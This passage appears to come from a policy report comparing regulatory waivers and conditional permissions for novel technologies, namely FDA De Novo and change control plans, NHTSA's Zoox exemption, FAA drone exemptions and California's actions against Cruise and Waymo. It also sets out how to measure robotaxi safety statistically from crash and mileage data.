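Premarket approval covers a single product. A De Novo decision also starts with one product, but it creates a legal category that other companies can use.

The maker of a new kind of device can ask the FDA to take it out of the highest risk class, either directly or after a failed 510(k) application. The maker has to explain why no existing device is comparable, why the risk is low or moderate, and which controls would manage that risk. If the FDA agrees, it defines a new type of device and, for a moderate-risk device, sets special controls, such as particular tests or warnings. A later company can then apply through 510(k) by claiming that its device is equivalent to the first one, known as the predicate, but its device has to meet the same controls.

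A device can be both a breakthrough and substantially equivalent to something already on the market, a combination that Stanford Law School calls surprising. One reason is that the FDA judges novelty when a company asks for designation, and it may not withdraw the status just because another breakthrough device reaches the market first. The slower device can then be cleared as substantially equivalent to the faster one. In February 2018 the FDA authorised Banyan Biomarkers' blood test for brain injury through De Novo. Abbott's test for the same condition followed through 510(k) in January 2021, and both are on the FDA's list of breakthrough devices.

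De Novo falls between a waiver and a categorical rule. Each later device of the same type still needs its own clearance, but its maker knows beforehand what it has to show, and the category does not expire. Zoox's exemption, by contrast, gives the next carmaker only a precedent, and NHTSA will have to make a new finding for each vehicle. Congress allowed the FDA to create a device category through an order on one application, without the rulemaking that the FAA thought necessary for class exemptions. This is much faster, but competitors and patients have no formal chance to comment on the controls before they take effect.

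The category can also drift, because each product only has to resemble an earlier one and small differences can add up over several generations. Dhawan and colleagues cite research on surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Of these, 97% traced back to six devices from before 1976, and 16% had links to predicates that had been recalled. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended phasing out 510(k). Special controls reduce the problem in newer categories, because every later device has to pass the same tests.

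### IDx-DR, the autonomous eye test

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment helps, but many people with diabetes do not have their eyes examined every year. The company IDx developed IDx-DR, software that tests for this damage in an ordinary clinic. A member of staff with a few hours' training photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. No doctor has to interpret the images. The FDA gave IDx-DR breakthrough designation and authorised it through De Novo on 11 April 2018.

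IDx had tested the software on 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, and the final analysis covered 819 of them. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades served as the correct answers. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published the trial in npj Digital Medicine in 2018.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
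|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software advises a retest in a year | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The software caught 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures beat the targets the company had set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. The margin on sensitivity was narrow, and with only 198 cases the true figure could be a few points below the target.

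The share of referrals that are correct depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, 173 of the 238 referrals were correct, or 73%. If only 10% of a clinic's patients had the disease, the software would correctly refer about 87 people in every 1,000 and wrongly refer about 95, so more than half of the referrals would be unnecessary. That may still be worthwhile, since an unnecessary eye examination does far less harm than lost sight.

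The FDA had an easier task here than NHTSA has with driving software. IDx-DR gives one result for each patient, which specialists can check, so a trial with a few hundred participants can measure how often the software is wrong. A robotaxi makes a long series of decisions, most of which have no single correct answer.

The De Novo decision created a category called retinal diagnostic software devices. Its special controls require clinical data on accuracy under the expected conditions of use, a training programme for operators, and a test of whether the training works. The company must also write a protocol specifying how large a technical change must be to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The controls do not set a minimum score for what the company measures.

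The FDA has since cleared two other companies' products in this category, both through 510(k): Eyenuk's EyeArt in August 2020 and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in November 2022. Neither is on the list of breakthrough devices. In Eyenuk's own trial, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 85.0%, so it missed fewer cases than IDx-DR but raised more false alarms. The FDA evidently does not require an equivalent product to strike the same balance between missed cases and false alarms.

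As the first applicant, IDx had to persuade the FDA that software could make this decision alone. But it was then the only company in the category for 28 months, and its competitors had to produce their own evidence because the controls require clinical data.

### Approving software updates in advance

A company that sells diagnostic software will want to improve it, but a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make specified changes later without another application. NHTSA instead revises its conditions for Zoox as it goes along.

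A plan has three parts. The company first describes the changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will develop and test each one, including the results the new version must achieve before release. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and says how it will control those risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

Suppose the maker of an eye test wants its software to work with a second camera. The company's plan could specify the minimum image quality, the number of patients it will test, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. If the new version passes, the company can release it and record the results. If it fails, the company has to keep the old version or submit a new application. The company could not use the plan to add a test for glaucoma, because that would change the device's purpose.

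The FDA tried the idea before Congress gave it explicit authority. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, a breakthrough device that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with such a plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. To guard against drift, the law requires a competitor that claims equivalence to compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a version updated later under the plan.

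These plans depend on the quality of their tests. If a company tries twenty retrained versions on the same set of images and releases the one that passes, that version may have passed partly by luck. Using new test data for each update would reduce this risk, but the data are expensive to collect. A plan also cannot cover an improvement that nobody has thought of, so it suits routine updates better than a redesign.

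By 2026 these plans were an established option for medical devices. The FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Its advice on AI devices is still developing. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI was again among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

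## Setting conditions and enforcing them after permission is given

The FDA uses change control plans to settle in advance how a company may update its product. NHTSA settled less in advance when it exempted Zoox, and relies on conditions that apply while the cars are in service. These conditions protect people only if the agency can tell whether the company is following them and can act when it is not.

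### What each condition is for

The table sets out the main types of condition. The Zoox terms come from Baker Donelson and from the insurance trade publication Carrier Management.

| Condition | Purpose | Zoox's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet cap | Limits the harm if the agency has misjudged the system | 2,500 vehicles a year |
| Expiry date | Forces a new decision once there is more evidence | Two years, to 31 July 2028 |
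| Limits on place, weather and use | Keep the system out of situations it may not handle | No driving in adverse weather; no unaccompanied children under eight; published maps of where the cars run |
| Limits on ownership | Keep one company responsible for the fleet | No sales to the public |
| Human supervision | Gives a vehicle in difficulty help from a person | Trained remote assistants available at all times, all in the United States |
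| Reports | Reveal problems early and supply evidence for a later rule | Monthly reports, plus crash data, video and police reports after incidents |
| Notice of changes | Warns the agency that its evidence may be out of date | Notice of major software and hardware releases |
| Power to suspend | Stops the harm while the agency investigates | NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization, and order the whole fleet to stop |

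Caps and expiry dates are the easiest conditions to enforce, since an official only has to count vehicles and check a calendar. But under NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, an exemption's expiry date only limits how long a manufacturer may build the vehicles. Those built in that time must follow the terms of the grant for as long as they exist, so Zoox could still be running its cars in 2030. If Zoox applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption expires, it can also keep building until NHTSA decides. This protects a firm from a slow agency, but it also lets the agency pass the expiry date without reviewing anything.

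The other conditions depend more on the company. A ban on driving in bad weather works only if someone, or the car itself, notices the weather in time. Before Zoox's recent recall, its cars might not have detected heavy smoke, so they could have broken a visibility limit without anyone knowing. An available remote assistant can help a car that asks for help, but may never hear about one that has misread the road and keeps driving. The number of assistants also matters, because a power cut could leave dozens of cars needing help at once.

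Zoox's monthly reports cover times when the driving system disengaged, lane departures, and traffic citations. These events are much more common than serious crashes, so they can reveal a problem in a fleet too small to have had many crashes. Zoox also has to tell NHTSA about major software releases. Notice takes less work for both sides than approval, but NHTSA has to assess a new version quickly if it wants to object before thousands of cars are using it.

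The power to stop every car at once suits a fleet that runs the same software, since a fault in one car is probably present in all of them. But if hundreds of cars halted where they were, they would block traffic and ambulances, so the agency and the company should agree beforehand on how the cars will complete their trips or cut them short, and where they will park.

### Operational authorizations

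The demonstration exemption that Zoox received in August 2025, for example, had fixed terms. It covered only the cars that NHTSA had listed, so Zoox had to ask for permission again to add another, even one of the same model. This was workable for a small demonstration fleet, but a commercial service that adds cars and cities every few months would repeatedly need new permissions.

Fixed terms are even harder to set because the software changes. Terms that NHTSA writes for the first version will hold back a better version a year later, but terms written for the version it expects in a year will be too loose on the first day. In its June 2025 letter, NHTSA cited this problem as a cause of delay.

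NHTSA now splits the permission into two documents. The exemption releases the car from parts of the safety standards, and an operational authorization sets where and how the cars may run. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the exemption, so the company can start immediately under cautious terms. The company can later ask NHTSA for a modified authorization to add a location, change a term or use a new capability.

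The split also makes it easier to take permission away. Under the guidance, NHTSA may modify or terminate an exemption if it no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law, or if the company obtained it with false or misleading information. The agency can suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion, according to Baker Donelson. It can therefore take the cars off the road first and decide about the exemption later. Zoox's large investment depends on an authorization that officials can withdraw quite freely, the kind of dependence that critics of waivers worry about.

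#### The missing round of public comment

The main objection to updatable terms is that they can change after the public has commented. Suppose NHTSA first allows Zoox to run in dry weather on the streets of two cities, and later adds snow, faster roads and a third city. Residents of the third city may have had no reason to comment on the original application, and may get no chance to comment on the change.

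Parts of NHTSA's procedure partly meet this objection, although the agency does not discuss it when explaining operational authorizations in its guidance. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on possible terms and conditions as well as on the merits of Zoox's application. It has also invited comments on the guidance. Once an authorization is in the public docket, anyone can petition the agency to modify or terminate the exemption, and the agency will publish notice of the petition in the Federal Register.

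This is only a partial answer, because people can comment on the possible terms at the start but can complain about later ones only after they take effect. The company is in a better position because NHTSA discusses the conditions with it before granting an exemption, to avoid "unduly burdening" it, and because later expansions will usually begin with a request from the company.

An agency could use different procedures for tightening and loosening the terms of a waiver. It should be able to tighten terms at once, since a delay could lead to injuries. When a company asks for a substantial expansion, the agency could publish the request and take comments for two or three weeks. The company would keep its existing service in the meantime, so it would lose less from the wait than an applicant with no permission. Minor changes would not need a comment period.

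### The 2016 audit of drone oversight

The FAA attached about 30 conditions to a typical drone exemption, and by August 2016 more than 5,500 operators had to follow such conditions. In an audit published that December, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA had no risk-based process for supervising these operators.

The auditors worked from October 2015 to October 2016. They watched headquarters staff process exemptions and airspace approvals, and reviewed selected exemptions, inspection records and enforcement data. They met staff from 4 of the FAA's 77 district offices, chosen for their high drone activity, and interviewed safety inspectors, regional specialists and air traffic controllers. They also analysed 1,411 reports of drone sightings from November 2014 to January 2016. The audit is good evidence that certain failures happened, but it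 does not show how common they were, because four busy offices are not a representative sample.

#### What the auditors found

The FAA reviewed applications lightly and did not check after approval whether operators understood or met their conditions. One operator flew a mile from a major airport, although the exemption required him to stay five nautical miles away unless the airport had agreed. He told the local office that he had not read and understood the exemption, and the FAA sent a warning letter. Another operator went ahead with a film shoot that its exemption did not permit, even though the FAA had advised against it, and the FAA took enforcement action.

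Inspectors often did not know where to find operators. The FAA recorded only a mailing address for each exemption holder, which might be that of the lawyer who filed the petition. One operator flew in 12 places across 6 states in one month. Local offices routinely received advance notice only of filmmaking flights, and even then, unlike with crewed aircraft, they did not have to approve or reject the plans.

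Exemption holders had to report to the FAA each month on where they had flown, which aircraft they had used and any incidents. But these reports went to the air traffic branch, which passed them to Flight Standards, the branch responsible for inspectors, only on request. For four months, one holder's reports showed that it was flying at night and without a registration number, both of which broke its conditions. Nobody acted until a regional inspector asked for the reports while looking into a complaint. The reporting condition had worked as intended, but the FAA had not assigned anyone to analyse the reports.

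Inspectors also had little training on drones. As of April 2016 they had two online courses, and the FAA had last revised the newer one in January 2014, eight months before it granted the first exemption. The agency gave inspectors some guidance on unauthorised flights in August 2015, but cancelled it the following March and told them to use the handbook chapter for crewed aircraft. Inspectors at three of the four offices complained that weekly calls with headquarters did not give them direct answers.

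By April 2016 the FAA had opened 30 enforcement actions against drone operators and closed 18 of them, collecting $22,805, or about $1,270 per closed case. In one of the 30, it had proposed a $1.9 million penalty for 47 unauthorised flights in busy airspace and over cities. Over the same period it sent at least 625 educational letters. Its policy was to teach operators the rules first and consider formal discipline only for wilful violations.

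Reported drone sightings rose from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015, and 71% of those the auditors analysed were at or above 400 feet, the usual limit. These figures are weak evidence about exemption holders, because the FAA had not verified the reports and many of the people breaking the rules had no approval.

#### The FAA's response

The FAA had not made planned inspections a priority because it considered small drones low risk. The auditors replied that the full range of risks was unknown. Researchers had not yet established, for example, what would happen if an airliner's engine sucked in a drone. The FAA's position was partly reasonable, because an agency with few inspectors should send them to airlines before small-drone operators. But low risk does not justify collecting thousands of reports without analysing them, since reading a report takes far less time than visiting an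 operator.

The auditors made six recommendations, covering guidance, training, inspections, a risk-based plan, connecting databases and sharing data with local offices. The FAA agreed with all six and asked the auditors to close the first four, saying it had already dealt with them. The auditors declined without more information. For example, the FAA wanted to use its inspection plan for crewed aircraft but did not explain how inspectors would choose which drone operators to visit. It planned to start sharing data with local offices by November 2017 and to connect its databases by the end of March 2018, more than a year after its general drone rule had replaced most of the exemptions.

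### Withdrawing permission in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing driverless cars and another for deployment, meaning service to the public. It can restrict or suspend either permit, which gives it power over companies such as Waymo that do not need a federal exemption.

#### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

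According to the DMV, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the whole video. Whichever account is right, the DMV did not receive its own copy of the full footage, the most important evidence, until 13 October, halfway through the 22 days. It suspended the permits 11 days later.

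Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty because it had left the dragging out of its crash reports to NHTSA. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The suspension was only one reason, but it shows how badly losing a permit can hurt a company with one product.

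#### Waymo, 2026

The DMV's action against Waymo was narrower. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to both testing and deployment, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

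Six days is quick, but the problem dated back to May, when Waymo cars drove into construction zones. The company had paused freeway rides and recalled its software. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) said the DMV had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after those incidents. The freeway bar came nearly six months after the May incidents. The earlier measures probably made the November decision easier, since the DMV could show that a milder response had not worked.

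Waymo responded by pausing driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority in the last three, but the cars there could well have had the same fault. Waymo continued freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel, as well as its city service.

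The DMV had reason to treat repeated incursions into construction zones as a hazard without waiting for a death, because people work there on foot. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, but a good average over all roads can hide a serious weakness in one setting.

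A restriction on one type of road also does less damage than a full suspension. Waymo can keep earning money and collect evidence with its supervised tests. The DMV was right to go further with Cruise because it could not rely on the company's account of its own safety, and that affected every road where its cars drove.

The Waymo order also has weaknesses. It became public only on 17 November, six days after it took effect, although it mattered to regulators and passengers in other states. Before the DMV lets the cars back on freeways, it wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timetable, and "reliably" is vague unless the department specifies which tests the cars must pass and how often.

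### Staff and data

In each of these cases, the regulator relied partly on information from outside the company. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, and the FAA learned of the night flights from a complaint. The Interstate 280 incident involved the highway patrol and became widely known through a video. An agency therefore needs a way for police, road crews and the public to report problems, and someone to compare those reports with the company's. Zoox's duty to supply video and police reports should also make it harder for the company to leave out part of an incident.

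The data must reach the people who can act on it, in a form they can search. FAA inspectors used a database that mixed drone incidents with training sessions and staff meetings, which made it nearly useless for spotting trends. If the monthly reports had recorded the start time of each flight in a standard field, a simple program could have flagged the night flights in the first month.

People still have to do some of the work. If all 5,500 exemption holders had flown every month, they would have filed 66,000 reports a year. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken 11,000 hours, or about six full-time staff working 1,800 hours a year. Visiting one holder in twenty each year, at 16 hours a visit, would have taken another 4,400 hours, or between two and three staff. These times are illustrative, but a team of nine would have been small for an agency that was approving several hundred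 operators a month.

Supervising Zoox requires fewer people with more specialised skills. NHTSA has only one company's reports to read, but it needs engineers who can tell from video and vehicle data whether a lane departure was a harmless correction or a sign of a fault. It also needs someone available at all hours with the authority to stop the fleet if danger is imminent.

An agency choosing between waivers and a general rule should count the time it will spend supervising waiver holders. In the drone example, supervision takes 2.8 hours per holder each year, or 5.6 hours over a two-year exemption. If a summary grant takes 10 hours to review, supervision increases the agency's time per holder by more than half. An agency that plans only for the review will probably approve more operators than it can supervise.

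## Measuring safety under a waiver regime

When Zoox's exemption comes up for renewal in 2028, NHTSA will have to use two years of reports to judge how safe the cars have been. A clean record under a waiver is weak evidence of safety, partly because of who holds waivers and partly because serious accidents are rare. But if nobody has died by then, Zoox will cite that record, and so will anyone who wants a general rule for cars without manual controls.

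### Who is in the record

Waiver holders are not a representative sample of the firms that would operate under a general rule. They had enough money and enough confidence in their product to apply, and the agency approved them while rejecting some other applicants. A general rule allows every firm that meets its terms to operate, including firms that would never have won a waiver.

Strict conditions also limit what a good record can show. The FAA's general drone rule dropped the requirement for a crewed-aircraft certificate and made the separate observer optional. The exempted flights could not show whether these changes would cause more accidents, because the exempted operators had always had both. Similarly, Zoox may not drive in adverse weather, so two good years will not show how its cars handle snow.

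Firms that do badly tend to drop out, which can make the remaining group look safer. Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian, lost its California permits and later its GM funding, so a study of the companies now carrying passengers would omit it. Selection can also make a group look worse. For example, the novelty of breakthrough devices can account for some of their recalls.

To find out whether removing the steering wheel and pedals makes a car less safe, NHTSA also needs a comparison group, ideally cars that have these controls but run the same software as Zoox's cars on the same streets. A comparison between companies is much less informative. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of California's disengagement reports, in which companies recorded how often their cars stopped driving themselves during tests. Each company chose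 its own vehicles and routes, so one that tested on quiet suburban roads could report fewer disengagements than a rival with better software.

A strict scheme may also look safer than it is because some operators will not wait for permission. The drone operator that faced a proposed $1.9 million penalty, for example, had made dozens of flights without permission. Exemption holders' reports do not include accidents on such flights, so the agency may credit its strictness for a low accident count that omits the most careless operators. If the agency then made waivers easier to get, some of those operators would apply and start reporting, and recorded accidents could rise even as the true number fell.

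### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true death rate is r per mile, the chance of this is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a fleet with a rate above 3/n would probably have had at least one death. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which treats 3/n as the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence.

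To show that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, its upper limit has to be no higher than the human rate:

n = 3 / human death rate

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, which is close to the US rate in 2024, a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death. If each vehicle drives 40,000 miles a year, Zoox's demonstration fleet of 105 would need about 60 years, and the 5,000 vehicles its exemption allows would need 15 months.

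As human drivers become safer, it takes longer to show that a machine is at least as safe. The human rate has since fallen to 1.10 for 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). That raises the requirement to 273 million miles, or 65 years for the small fleet and about 16 months for the large one. The latest official estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. But the full-year figure is the better guide, because the death rate tends to be lower early in the year.

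But Zoox will not have all 5,000 cars on the first day. If it adds them evenly over two years, it will have driven about 200 million miles when the exemption expires. That is less than the 273 million miles it would need even with a perfect record.

The test is also hard for a safe fleet to pass. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 273 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none. After one death, the fleet needs about 431 million miles in total to support the same conclusion. So a regulator that insists on statistical proof based on deaths will usually wait years, even if the vehicles are much safer than human drivers.

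Less serious events happen more often, so they allow conclusions sooner. The table applies the rule of three to several outcomes. The death rate is the national figure for 2025, and the other rates for human drivers are estimates that Waymo publishes for the city streets where its robotaxis run.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 105 vehicles | Time for 5,000 vehicles |
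|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 273 million | 65 years | 16 months |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3.4 years | 26 days |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 5 months | 3 days |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 10 weeks | 1.5 days |

A fleet can have some injury crashes, which are among the more common outcomes, and still be shown to be safer than human drivers. In one year, the 105 vehicles would drive 4.2 million miles, over which human drivers would have about 16 injury crashes. If the fleet had three, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1.8 per million miles, less than half the human rate. An agency could gather this evidence within the term of a two-year exemption, although it should wait long enough to cover different seasons and traffic.

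A low rate of injury crashes does not guarantee a low death rate. Human drivers have a fairly stable ratio of minor crashes to fatal ones, but software could avoid nearly all the minor ones and still fail fatally in some rare situation. An agency can use injury crashes to decide whether a fleet should grow, as long as it keeps counting deaths afterwards.

### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

A regulator has to know about crashes to calculate any of these rates. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report them under its Standing General Order, which covers both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. The order names the companies that must report, currently 106 according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

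The duty to report crashes does not depend on whether a vehicle has an exemption. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses reports from 2021 to 2024. Its sample includes 53 Zoox crashes, all from before the company had an exemption. Under Section 333, by contrast, the FAA required monthly reports only from drone operators with an exemption. Reporting rules work better if they apply to everyone who carries out an activity, with or without permission.

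NHTSA relaxed the order from 16 June 2025. A company now has five days, up from one, to report a crash that kills someone, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The same deadline applies if a crash sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For driverless systems, it also applies if a vehicle has to be towed.

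Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, driverless-car companies must report less serious crashes once a month. They used to have to report even trivial contact, but can now leave out a minor crash if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, unless the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. NHTSA also no longer requires several companies to report the same crash, or any company to file a report for a month without crashes. It estimates that complying with the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

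The damage threshold makes the reports easier to compare with police records, since many states require drivers to report crashes only above a similar amount. But it makes a company's record harder to follow over time, because minor crashes in which another driver hit the robotaxi have largely dropped out of the data, while those in which the robotaxi hit something remain. A comparison of 2024 with 2026 may therefore show fewer crashes and a larger share in which the robotaxi hit something, even if its driving has not changed. Consumer Reports (2025) criticised the revision for doing little about companies that fail to report crashes.

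The main weakness of NHTSA's crash-reporting order as a measure of safety is that it does not require companies to report mileage. A company with twice as many crashes as its rival may have driven three times as far, and so have a lower crash rate. In 2026, several commenters asked for changes. NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It said that adding mileage would change the order's focus and the burden on companies, and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation.

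Requiring companies to report mileage would add little to their work. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report driverless crashes. If each also filed its mileage monthly, and each filing took two hours, as NHTSA estimates for a crash report, the filings would take about 1,600 hours a year in total, adding roughly 8% to the present reporting burden. NHTSA plans to turn its crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation, which would be a good time to add mileage.

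### Waymo's record

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which did not need a federal exemption because its robotaxis kept their steering wheels and pedals. Its results are therefore evidence of how well its software drives, but not of whether it is safe to remove the controls. Waymo also publishes its mileage voluntarily.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less common. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less common, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

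Waymo takes its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from state police records for the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

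#### An independent comparison

Teoh and colleagues instead asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They removed duplicates from 1,692 reports, leaving 977 incidents, and then excluded those that were not real crashes, were not on public roads or happened while a person was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and answered yes or maybe for 22%. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles.

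Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% fewer). The results for particular types of crash are much less certain. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often, but that figure is based on only two crashes. They had three crashes with cyclists, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from far below that of human drivers to more than three times as high.

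Both analyses find that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers, but they differ on the size of the reduction, mainly because they use different human crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo concentrates on the streets its cars use most and adds unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. The reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by that of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's method comes closer to comparing crash rates on the same streets, but it relies more on modelling.

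Teoh and colleagues also relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions, so their study is not fully independent. Companies can redact the descriptions, and the wording may affect how others classify a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other, based on the descriptions. Data on where the vehicles made contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only 7 of them.

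#### Empty cars and careful drivers

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so a crash can injure fewer people. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Among 167 driverless crashes from several companies, Jang found that someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty robotaxi and 44% of those with people on board, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. By this estimate, empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between robotaxis and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone.

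Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good reason to think most of the reduction comes from avoiding crashes. Having fewer people in cars may also be a benefit, but robotaxis could offset some of it by adding empty trips to the roads.

The average human crash rates also include crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing robotaxis with these averages is the right way to estimate how they change safety on today's roads. It does not show that a robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person, and Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

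#### What remains uncertain

There is still little evidence on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports for 2021 to 2024. In the same years and areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate of about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of driving Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo has driven much further since, but does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low.

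Another gap is that Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so its 82% reduction does not measure how its cars handle the freeway construction closures that led California to restrict them in November 2026. Analysts raised a related reservation, that the cars run only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they have operated, but this evidence does not cover other companies. The IIHS researchers counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to include in their study, but they could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox because they had no comparable mileage for either company. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring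 of a large-scale expansion".

### Drone accidents and sightings

The Section 333 exemptions produced much poorer evidence. Because the FAA did not analyse the holders' monthly reports, it could not work out how often exempted flights went wrong. Even a rough total of flying hours would have helped. For example, if 5,500 holders had each flown 50 hours in a year without seriously injuring anyone, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 1.1 serious injuries per 100,000 hours.

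Sighting reports cannot measure how safely exempted operators fly. An airline pilot who glimpses a drone can rarely tell whether an exempted photographer, a hobbyist or an unapproved business is flying it, and may not have seen a drone at all. Registration, which began in December 2015, could help the FAA trace a drone that crashed, but not one that flew away.

The FAA had granted only 24 exemptions by early February 2015, so exemption holders can hardly have caused most of the drone sightings in 2014. Sightings more than quadrupled in 2015 as exemptions multiplied, but exempted drones did not necessarily cause the increase, because people without exemptions were buying drones too.

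The drones' altitude also could not show whether exempted operators were safer than hobbyists. Many drones were seen at or above 400 feet, but they may have belonged to people without exemptions or to holders violating the conditions of their exemptions. The sightings were still a reason to worry about drones near aircraft.

### What to collect from the first day

The table lists the data a regulator should collect from the start, because missing data is hard to recover years later, especially from a company that has closed. Several items are based on recommendations by Teoh and colleagues or on problems Jang found in NHTSA's data.

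| Data | Why the regulator will need it |
|---|---|
| Miles or flying hours each month, by place, type of road or airspace, and software version | Turns counts into rates and shows whether an update made things worse |
| One record for each accident, with injuries graded on the scale that police use | Avoids double counting and allows comparison with human drivers |
| Who or what was in control just before impact, including any remote operator | Separates the software's performance from that of people |
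| Number of people on board | Separates better driving from empty vehicles |
| Type of damage, and the reason for any tow | Gives a fairer measure of how serious the crash was |
| Weather, light and speed | Shows which conditions the record covers |
| Applications refused or withdrawn, and permissions suspended | Shows how far the agency selected the holders |
| Accidents and complaints involving operators without permission | Shows what the holders' record leaves out |

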